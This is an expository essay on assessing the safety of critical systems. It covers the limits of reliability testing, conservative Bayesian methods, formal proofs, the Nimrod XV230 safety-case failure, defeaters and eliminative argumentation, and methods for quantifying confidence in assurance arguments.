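Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of a system failure in any one hour could be as high as one in a hundred.

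John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately developed versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Using several versions may still improve reliability, but multiplying their failure rates does not show by how much. Testing also cannot establish independence for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

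Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A flight control system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years of testing to show that it met their target. A system receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They thought this would seldom help with real-time systems, but it suits equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. To show that such a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, its maker needs to test it on about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which takes three weeks if each lasts a minute.

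Both 1993 papers concluded that testing could not show that a system met the most extreme reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini added that combining tests with a good process record would help only slightly. Even if a team had built a reliable enough system, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returned to that conclusion about 20 years later and found that it had mostly held. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but the value of that testing is limited by the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle overlooks one kind of wrong dose, more tests will not reveal the error. Targets had also become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of one in ten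 million demands, and the one for a proposed newer reactor needed one in a billion.

Other authors have credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that evidence can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set one and call the idea absurd, because a reactor protection system may in principle be a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves very large connected systems. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect.

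Some engineers conclude instead that probabilities have no place in judging design faults, since they tempt people into false precision. They would rather insist on better working practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that one cannot say which practices are better without asking how often the resulting systems will have accidents. This seems right, though it does not supply the missing accident rates.

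### Starting from prior confidence

In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that a good record of design and review is a reason to think that software may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail, but not that it fails once in 10,000 demands rather than once in 1,000. This is because careful design and review aim to leave no faults at all.

Estimating the chance that a channel has no faults is useful in a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Suppose testing shows that a complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 10% chance that a much simpler channel contains any fault. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simpler one cannot fail unless it has a fault. The chance of system failure on a demand is therefore at most 10% of one in 10,000, or one in 100,000. This calculation does not assume that the channels tend to fail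 on different inputs. However, the result can be too low if a single mistake, such as an error in the shared requirements, has made both estimates too optimistic.

Confidence in perfection can also make failure-free testing more informative. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to give a prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly do. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an alternative, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation considers every prior consistent with that statement and gives the worst result.

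Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system cannot fail, but makes no claim about how unreliable it might be if it can. The system then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. To find the worst case, imagine 10,000 such systems, of which 9,000 cannot fail and 1,000 can.

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 systems are perfect and the other 1,000 are flawed, and that a system passes a test if it handles 1,000 demands without failing. If the flawed systems fail once in 100 demands, practically none will pass, so a system that passes is almost certainly perfect. If they fail once in 100,000 demands, about 990 will pass, but a system that passes has only about a one in a million chance of failing on the next demand. The worst case lies between these. If the flawed systems fail once in 1,000 demands, about 368 will pass along with the 9,000 perfect ones. The expected number of failures on the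 next demand is then 0.368 among 9,368 systems, so a system that passes has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of failing.

In general, if q is the failure probability of a flawed system, the chance of failure on the next demand is

0.1 × q × (1 − q)^1000 ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^1000].

The chance of failure on the next demand is greatest, at 3.9 in 100,000, when q is slightly over one in 1,000. Mixing different kinds of flawed system cannot make it higher. An assessor who started with no opinion would put the chance at about one in 1,000, so the prior confidence lowers the estimate by a factor of about 25. Testing is still needed, and bringing the worst case down to one in a billion would take about 39 million failure-free demands.

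The 90% probability that the product is perfect may be wrong. Eight perfect products from the same process would justify it under the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, but nobody can observe that a product is perfect. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that expert judgement will remain important.

"Worst-case" calculations also have limits. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to assessors who give probabilities for several ranges of failure rate, and to tests in which some failures occur. They stress that a result is conservative only for a particular question, because the prior that gives the worst answer to one question may not give the worst answer to another. The calculation also assumes that each demand is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Salako and Muhammad cite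 earlier work showing that even small departures from this assumption can matter a great deal. If failures come in clusters, for example, 1,000 successes in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than the calculation implies.

One failure would also prove that the system is not perfect. The assessor in the example has said nothing about flawed systems, so the worst-case chance of another failure would rise to almost 100%.

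### Backup claims

The same kind of doubt affects any very strong safety claim, including one that a regulator has accepted. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, mention the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the assessment before operation proved badly wrong. They give a simple formula for the risk of using a new system once. If the assessor has confidence p that the failure probability is at most a, and is sure that it is no more than b even if that claim is wrong, then the risk is at most

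p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If an assessor is 99% confident that a risk is one in a billion, and assumes it is one in 1,000 if that claim is wrong, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so claiming one in a trillion with the same confidence would make almost no difference.

Safe operation lowers this figure slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident in a failure probability of one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free missions to justify even a one in 10,000 risk for the next mission.

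In the workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) suggests including an explicit backup claim in the safety case. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. The safety analysis may also support a backup claim that the accident probability is at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim of one in ten million is wrong. If the backup claim is certain, the passenger's risk falls to about one in 100,000.

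Strigini observes that regulators like to see material supporting a backup claim, and thinks they are right, although it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. The backup helps most at the start of operation and adds little after a while, because a long safe record is itself strong evidence against the worst possibilities. In the airliner example, tens of thousands of uneventful flights would make an accident probability of one in 10,000 hard to believe even without the backup claim.

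Strigini's percentages for airliners are illustrations, not measurements. The 2024 paper calls for companies and regulators to study how often accepted safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Strigini lists as future work an analysis of airworthiness directives, the orders that regulators issue to correct unsafe aircraft. Until somebody collects such data, the formulas mainly show that the number that matters most is the chance that the main claim is wrong.

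### What a formal proof leaves open

The 3/T limit does not apply to a formal proof, because a proof covers every input instead of a sample. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but had not yet done so for any. They worried that a proof might contain a mistake, or that the mathematical description it covers might not match the real system.

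Software that checks each step of a proof largely prevents mistakes in the reasoning, and AI has made it practical to verify much more code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude, the company's AI model, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

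The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, a tool automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved, in about 180 million lines, that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. In the process, it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Both methods were applied to the same code, and the proofs clearly did better.

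EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. They do not cover an application that calls a different function or passes in a larger file, so a safety case that used these proofs would need further claims to cover those uses.

The proofs also rely on a model of the environment, in which the program runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux. They cover the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but somebody still has to check that the model matches the real processor and operating system. Most deployed software also runs on other chips. A week later, Leip (2026) published *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, which describes a comparable proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a more widely used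 type of processor that is harder to model. Leip believes that it is the first published proof of its kind. It covers that program on the type of processor it runs on, but still relies on a model of the environment.

The specification is the largest gap for a safety argument. Most of the 123-library work shows that programs do not crash or misuse memory, which is valuable for security but does not show that their answers are correct. An infusion pump could run for years without crashing and still deliver ten times the programmed dose. Engineers can prove stronger properties. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data compression method, follows the published standard, but somebody still has to decide that the standard describes what users need. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard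 part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the point, but the pump whose specification set no limit on the patient's button supports their argument. A formal proof would have confirmed that the pump's software met its specification, and the patient could still have taken an overdose.

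## How safety arguments go wrong and how reviewers look for faults

Some faults in a safety case are mistakes of reasoning that a careful reader can find in the text, and others come from how people wrote and checked it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, had both kinds.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan and turned towards its patrol area. The crew then received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They made their last radio call five minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

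Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister specialising in aviation, led the official inquiry. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, or possibly leaked from a coupling, and touched a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had brought fuel and heat together in stages, fitting the first hot duct in about 1969, extending the system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave later put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to a conference on Piper Alpha. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage containing the pipes, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

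Preparing the safety case should have revealed this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the inquiry's report in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

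According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" at the handover in 2004. The fire hazard at the hot duct, numbered H73, was in both groups. BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without having read any of them.

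The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look for new dangers, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the inquiry compared the work to archaeology, because the people preparing the safety case dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for gaps in its safety.

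Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of XV230. Such judgements are easier to make after an accident, but this one has good support. A fire at the hot duct was already a numbered entry on the hazard list, so someone could have addressed it without unusual foresight by reading the list and finishing the assessment.

### From safety cases to "risk cases"

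Haddon-Cave has called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them but change how people write them. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen common faults in the military cases of the time. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents in obscure language. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring their age. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and paid little attention to the argument.

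Many of these complaints were old. Lord Cullen had heard similar ones during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, when a former railway inspector told him that auditors concentrated on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

The inquiry recommended that the Ministry write its own safety cases, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the equipment a major role. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and that nobody should assume safety at the outset. Specialists at the University of York had similarly advised people writing safety cases for older equipment to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and to show where work remains. A Nimrod case written this way would have had to present H73 as unfinished work.

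Writing the case in-house would not have been enough to save Nimrod XV230. Haddon-Cave said in speeches that the case was outsourced, but the Ministry's own team declared hazard H73 tolerable. Involving the crews seems more promising, since they knew how the aircraft behaved in service, but very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed.

The government accepted almost all of the inquiry's recommendations, and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, started work in April 2010. But the proposed name has not replaced "safety case", which the Ministry's 2024 guidance still uses.

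### Fallacies in real safety cases

Reviewers can also look for known kinds of bad reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, examined three published safety cases. Two of the authors read each case separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a list.

The first case, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, supported a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The reviewers looked at nine pages of diagrams and found 29 fallacies. Sixteen were cases of "using the wrong reasons", where the support offered had little to do with the claim. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was relevant. The other three merely reported that someone had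 specified various parts of the training.

EUROCONTROL's preliminary case for managing Europe's whole airspace had 14 fallacies in two pages of diagrams. One version of the argument covered the safety of each region separately, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The third case, for a Swiss radioactive waste store in a clay formation, had only two fallacies. One was a claim, made without evidence, that uncertainties had been treated conservatively.

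The study was small, and the reviewers chose cases that people without expert knowledge could follow. It does not show whether the systems were safe, but it suggests that a single reader can miss many fallacies. In the first case, the two reviewers agreed on only four of 29 fallacies, partly because one of them stopped marking a recurring mistake. But even leaving out the 16 examples of "using the wrong reasons", they agreed on none of the remaining 13.

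Greenwell and colleagues then compared five general lists of fallacies and kept the 33 that seemed likely to occur in safety arguments. They grouped these by the kind of argument in which a reviewer would find them. The examples here use the invented infusion pump.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The argument assumes its conclusion | The maker defines a "credible" fault as one the cut-off circuit can stop, then claims that the circuit stops every credible fault |
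| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material hides a weak claim | Forty pages about the casing surround one line about the clamp |
| Fallacious appeals | An irrelevant authority, custom or comparison serves as evidence | Other makers use this clamp, so it must be good enough |
| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses probability or statistics | Ten working pumps support a claim of one failure in a million hours |
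| Unsupported assertions | A claim has no evidence | "There are no other hazards", although nobody has searched |
| Anecdotal arguments | The author generalises from some circumstances to all | The clamp closed on one brand of tubing, so it will close on any |
| Omission of key evidence | Something essential is missing | Each part works alone, but nobody has studied them together |
| Linguistic fallacies | Vague or shifting words mislead the reader | "Nurses can normally hear the alarm" |

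This work appeared three years before the Nimrod inquiry reported, but several of the fallacies it describes apply to the reasoning about Nimrod. Inferring safety from the absence of a disaster is "arguing from ignorance" unless someone has searched thoroughly for evidence of danger. The assumption that the aircraft was safe because of its record ignored available counter-evidence. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The record was also an unrepresentative sample, because much of it predated the permanent refuelling equipment and the heavier flying of the late 1990s. Finally, the safety case left 40% of its hazards open, so it omitted key evidence.

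The taxonomy would probably not have helped reviewers find the rest of what went wrong. Greenwell and colleagues left out deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it, yet BAE Systems concealed the state of its work. The taxonomy also omits wishful thinking, on the grounds that authors were unlikely to write it down. "Safe anyway" was an attitude among the people doing the work, so a reviewer who looks for fallacies in the text may find no trace of it.

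### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, distinguish three kinds by what they attack. Suppose the pump's maker argues that the clamp will prevent free flow on the ward because it closed in all 500 bench tests.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. A nurse reports that the drug ran freely into a patient after the tube came loose.
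- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The flow meter was faulty, so the tests may have missed a leak.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The tests were sound, but the ward uses softer tubing that the clamp may not grip.

Usage varies slightly. In *Assurance 2.0*, for instance, "undercutting" also covers evidence that is simply too weak.

Goodenough and colleagues developed a method now called eliminative argumentation. It goes back to Francis Bacon's idea that people should test a general statement by trying to rule out the ways it could be false. The writer of a safety argument lists the defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, and tries to remove each one with evidence or further argument. On this view, confidence grows as doubts are removed, so a successful test counts as support only once someone says which doubt it removes.

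Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The maker's evidence is that experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and that no user errors appear in the trial logs. An ordinary safety case might stop there, but Goodenough and colleagues also asked what could be wrong with the evidence or the conclusions drawn from it, and found six doubts.

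| Doubt | What it attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an older design | Evidence | Removed |
| The experts' review process was deficient | Step | Removed |
| The logs are inaccurate | Evidence | Removed |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Step | Removed |
| The users in the trials were not typical | Step | Remains |
| The conditions in the trials were not typical | Step | Remains |

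Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", meaning that four of the six doubts have been removed. It is not a fraction, or a two-thirds chance that the claim is true. The count also depends on how finely the author divides the doubts. If the maker split the doubt about too few trials into ten smaller ones and removed them all, the result would be 13|15, with the same two doubts left. They accept that the total matters little. A reviewer needs the list of remaining doubts, which here shows that the maker should run trials with ordinary nurses on a busy ward.

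The method also changes what engineers try to do. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical equipment, adopted it and asked the engineers who write its assurance cases to argue that the system is unsafe. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes this as making good use of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The paper is the company's account of its own practice and doesn't compare the results with cases prepared in the usual way, but the reasoning is plausible because an engineer whose task is to find problems has less reason to explain them away.

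### How Assurance 2.0 records doubts

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard, made defeaters a central part of *Assurance 2.0*, their proposal for more rigorous assurance cases. They keep the usual argument that the system is safe, but want the people writing it to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and to include the search and its results in the case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how this works in a software tool.

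A reviewer who suspects a problem attaches a doubt to the relevant point in the diagram, even if the doubt is as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates the doubt, the tool treats that point and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, as unsupported, and the case cannot count as complete.

Investigating a doubt means building a small argument for it. Suppose a reviewer objects that the pump's clamp will fail if a nurse fits another company's tubing. The objection depends on two subclaims, that the other tubing fits the pump and that the clamp does not close on it. If both are true, the reviewer has sustained the defeater, and the maker must change the pump, change the argument or, if the risk is small enough, accept it as a residual risk.

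But perhaps the pump has an unusual connector that no other company's tubing fits. The maker can then attach a second-level defeater to the first subclaim, supported by a test of the connector. If the second-level defeater holds up, it refutes the reviewer's objection. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a second-level defeater attack some part of the reasoning behind the first. If it just denies the objection, the maker has restated the original claim. A refuted defeater can remain in the file as a comment, so the next reviewer who thinks of other companies' tubing can see why it is not a problem.

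The tool treats each step and each item of evidence as sound until somebody challenges it. To work out which claims have support, it checks only that the evidence is present, so people must judge whether the evidence is any good. An argument that nobody has read can therefore look complete, and the tool cannot distinguish it from a flawless one. Reviewers should be suspicious of an argument with no recorded objections.

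If the Nimrod team had used such a tool and recorded H73 as an unresolved doubt, the tool would have shown the claim that the aircraft was safe as unsupported at the 2004 handover. It would then have been much harder to give the misleading impression that the work was finished. The final result might still have been the same, because the project team could have marked H73 as an acceptable residual risk, just as it actually classed the hazard "Tolerable", and the warning would have disappeared.

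*Assurance 2.0* has two further defences against one-sided reasoning, one of which is the countercase, a full assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the Nimrod, this would have been an argument that the aircraft was not safe, and the hot duct would have been an obvious place to start.

The other is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. If c is the claim and e is the evidence, one measure of the strength of the evidence is

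[P(e given c) − P(e given not c)] ÷ [P(e given c) + P(e given not c)].

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that fits either possibility, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet with no serious fire risk has a 99% chance of flying for 30 years without a fatal fire, and that a fleet with a dangerous duct has a 70% chance. The Nimrod's record would score 0.29/1.69, or 0.17. Now suppose that engineers inspect the duct and find no way for fuel to reach it. If the chance of this finding is 90% for a safe aircraft and 5% for a dangerous one, it scores 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers on these judgements, but asking the question behind the formula is enough to show the weakness of "safe anyway", because a dangerous Nimrod could easily have had the same record.

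### Doubts that nobody has thought of

Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard, which they call indefeasibility. The people who write a safety case must have dealt with every doubt they know about, and be sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They don't have to remove every doubt, and may consciously accept a small one after examining it.

A team can answer every recorded objection and still overlook a fatal hazard, and a long list of refuted defeaters might even make the team overconfident. *Assurance 2.0* says that a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts unknown to the people who wrote it. Taken literally, this would rule out every safety case, since there may always be such doubts.

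People can search for doubts more or less thoroughly, and a record of the search lets others judge how well they did. Countercases help, and so do deductive steps, because they force authors to state what would otherwise stay implicit. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that many people find it disturbing that doubts never run out. They answer that this is true of any safety case, because engineers always have to stop looking at some point, and eliminative argumentation just makes that decision visible.

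This is a good reason to record doubts, but it does not show that the search has found the important ones. The two reviewers in the fallacy study found few of the same problems, so a third would probably have found more. A second, independent search gives a rough check on the first. If it finds mostly new defeaters, the first team stopped too soon. Backup claims remain useful even when later searches find little, because they limit the risk if a doubt that nobody raised turns out to be justified.

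The objection also gives known doubts too little weight. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case may not have foreseen that fuel could overflow during refuelling, which was identified as the most likely source of the fuel only after new evidence reached the inquiry. But they had listed the hot duct as a hazard. Making the duct safe would have protected the aircraft from fuel leaking or overflowing from any source, including one they had not considered.

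### Defeater Cards and automated searches

Recorded doubts are of little use if nobody can understand them later. In *Defeater Cards* (June 2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues proposed a standard form for describing each doubt, or defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, including some on documentation in AI and software engineering, and derived 16 things that a good record should contain. The card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the developer has dealt with it.

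One of their examples concerns a small drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument depends on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. According to the card, the sensors sometimes disagree, and the drone keeps switching between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the card records that this is not possible on every airframe and that several sensors may still degrade together. A one-line defeater such as "unless the sensors disagree" would have left out the drone's behaviour, the test results, and the remedy and its limits.

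Gohar and colleagues also filled in a card for a molecular program, in which DNA strands carry out a computation, and published twelve more from seven other systems. These examples show that the cards can suit very different technologies, but the team has not yet tested with users whether they help reviewers find more faults or make better decisions. The cards also don't prevent clerical mistakes. In the drone example, the challenged claim is G1.2 in the text but C3.2 on the card.

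Automation might make the search for faults cheaper. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) started from the problem that reviewing safety arguments by hand takes expensive expertise. More recently, researchers have used language models to suggest defeaters, under human oversight. Gohar and colleagues warn that biases from a model's training can affect what it finds, so their card records which tools were used. A model that suggests hundreds of doubts also creates work, because under Assurance 2.0 each recorded doubt keeps the case open until someone has investigated it. The quality of the doubts matters more than their number, and Gohar and colleagues complain that several defeaters already in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

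They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and answers them all, but leaves out or misclassifies the serious ones. The card makes this somewhat harder because the developer has to give reasons for each dismissal. But the developer still decides which cards to write, so a reviewer has to look independently for doubts that were left out.

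## Putting a number on confidence in the whole argument

Some doubts remain in a finished safety case even after careful review, and someone has to decide whether they are small enough to accept. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to help by calculating a figure for confidence in the top claim. This figure measures how well the argument supports the claim, rather than how safe the system is. For example, an engineer might be 90% confident that a pump gives an overdose less than once in a million hours. Better tests could raise the 90% without any change to the pump.

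### The confidence argument

Assessors have to identify the doubts about a safety argument before they can weigh them. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed limiting the safety argument to claims about the system and putting the reasons for believing it in a separate confidence argument. The confidence argument covers each step from subclaims to a claim, each piece of context and each item of evidence. For each of these, its writer gives the grounds for belief, identifies what is unknown, and argues that the remaining gaps, which the paper calls "assurance deficits", are acceptable.

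Their example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such a fault and tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document. Another is that patients might alter their pumps, so the document no longer describes the devices. They answer that there are no reports of tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

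Such an argument can easily become larger than the one it supports. Hawkins and colleagues concede that covering every point may be impractical in a large case, and suggest starting with the parts that do most to reduce risk. They leave quantifying confidence to others; they think it could be expressed as a probability, but only after people have reasoned in words about where the doubts come from.

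### How small doubts add up

Suppose that a claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and that an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, so that finding one false would not change the assessor's view of the others, the confidence that all ten hold is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

Usually nobody knows how the subclaims depend on each other, so confidence in the whole argument can only be given as a range. With ten subclaims, each held with 95% confidence, the range is 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two subclaims can be false together, because the ten 5% doubts then add up to 50%. It is 95% if all ten are false in the same circumstances. In general, confidence in the whole is at most that of the weakest subclaim, and at least 100% minus the sum of the doubts.

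Real arguments are much larger. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) mentions an industrial case with about 500 nodes. If 200 of those were necessary claims, each held with 99% confidence, confidence in the whole argument would be 13% if the claims were independent, and anywhere from 0% to 99% without that assumption. To guarantee 95% confidence without assuming independence, the average doubt about each claim could be at most one in 4,000. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a small fragment with seven components and finds that each needs about 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%.

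This arithmetic also gives an argument a higher score if it leaves out a subclaim. Suppose an assessor of the hospital pump argument is 95% confident in each of the three subclaims about free flow, keying errors and software faults. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in all three is 86%. Adding the subclaim that over-delivery has no other credible cause, at 90%, lowers the result to 77%. The maker could therefore raise the score by deleting a subclaim that the argument needs. *Assurance 2.0*, which includes calculations of this kind, allows assessors to raise a result by hand to give credit for thoroughness, but the result then depends on how much credit the assessor thinks is fair.

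Claims that back each other up raise confidence instead, but how much they raise it again depends on what they have in common.

### Methods and their inputs

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a statement, and arrows show which statements affect the probability of others. It can represent shared weaknesses, such as the single flow meter used to test both the pump's software and its cut-off circuit. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the meter was accurate. If it was, the assessor is 98% confident in the software and 98% confident in the circuit. If it was not, both figures fall to 60%. Each part then has a 3.9% chance of being faulty. Multiplying these two probabilities gives a chance of about 0.15% that both parts are faulty, but the network gives 0.84%, more than five times as much.

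That small network needs five numbers. A claim that depends on ten yes-or-no statements can need 1,024, one for each combination, unless the assessor uses a formula as a shortcut. *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* reviews several proposals for using Bayesian networks in safety and finds that all of them relied largely on expert judgement for the numbers. It also describes an exercise in which 12 experts estimated how often an example system would fail, then revised their estimates after seeing each other's reasoning. Three still gave it a very high failure rate. Among the other nine, the highest average estimate was a hundred or a thousand times the lowest.

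An ordinary probability of 50% can mean that there is no evidence or strong evidence on both sides. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes the two by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose one item of evidence justifies a belief of 0.6 in a claim and leaves 0.4 uncertain, and an independent item justifies 0.7 and leaves 0.3 uncertain. Combining them leaves an uncertainty of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so belief rises to 0.88. The assessor must also say how strongly each item bears on the claim above it. According to Diemert and colleagues, one recent version needs four numbers for each node at the bottom of the argument and three for each node above. A case with 300 bottom nodes and 200 higher ones would need 1,800 numbers.

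*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) proposes a Dempster-Shafer method and criticizes earlier Bayesian proposals for not justifying the formulas they use to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in what supports it.

Subjective logic uses the same three quantities but can derive them from observations. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against, the usual formulas are

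belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The 500 successful tests of the pump's clamp give a belief of 0.996 and an uncertainty of 0.004. Five successful tests would give 0.71 and 0.29. The assessor also supplies a base rate, which determines how to treat the uncertain part when a single probability is needed. The assessor then combines opinions using different rules, depending on whether a claim needs all its subclaims, needs any one of them, or has several sources of evidence. Where there is nothing to count, experts again must supply the numbers.

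Eliminative argumentation expresses confidence as a count of eliminated doubts, such as 4|6 for four out of six, without using probabilities. But Graydon points out that the count can be high even when the claim is probably false, if nobody has thought of the doubts that matter.

### The NASA study

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages.

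Most of the papers supported their technique with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Only two techniques had any further evidence. For one, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments, but the researchers apparently used the same data to set up the technique and to test it. For the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments of evidence more accurate and eight were neutral, but these first impressions are not much evidence that it works.

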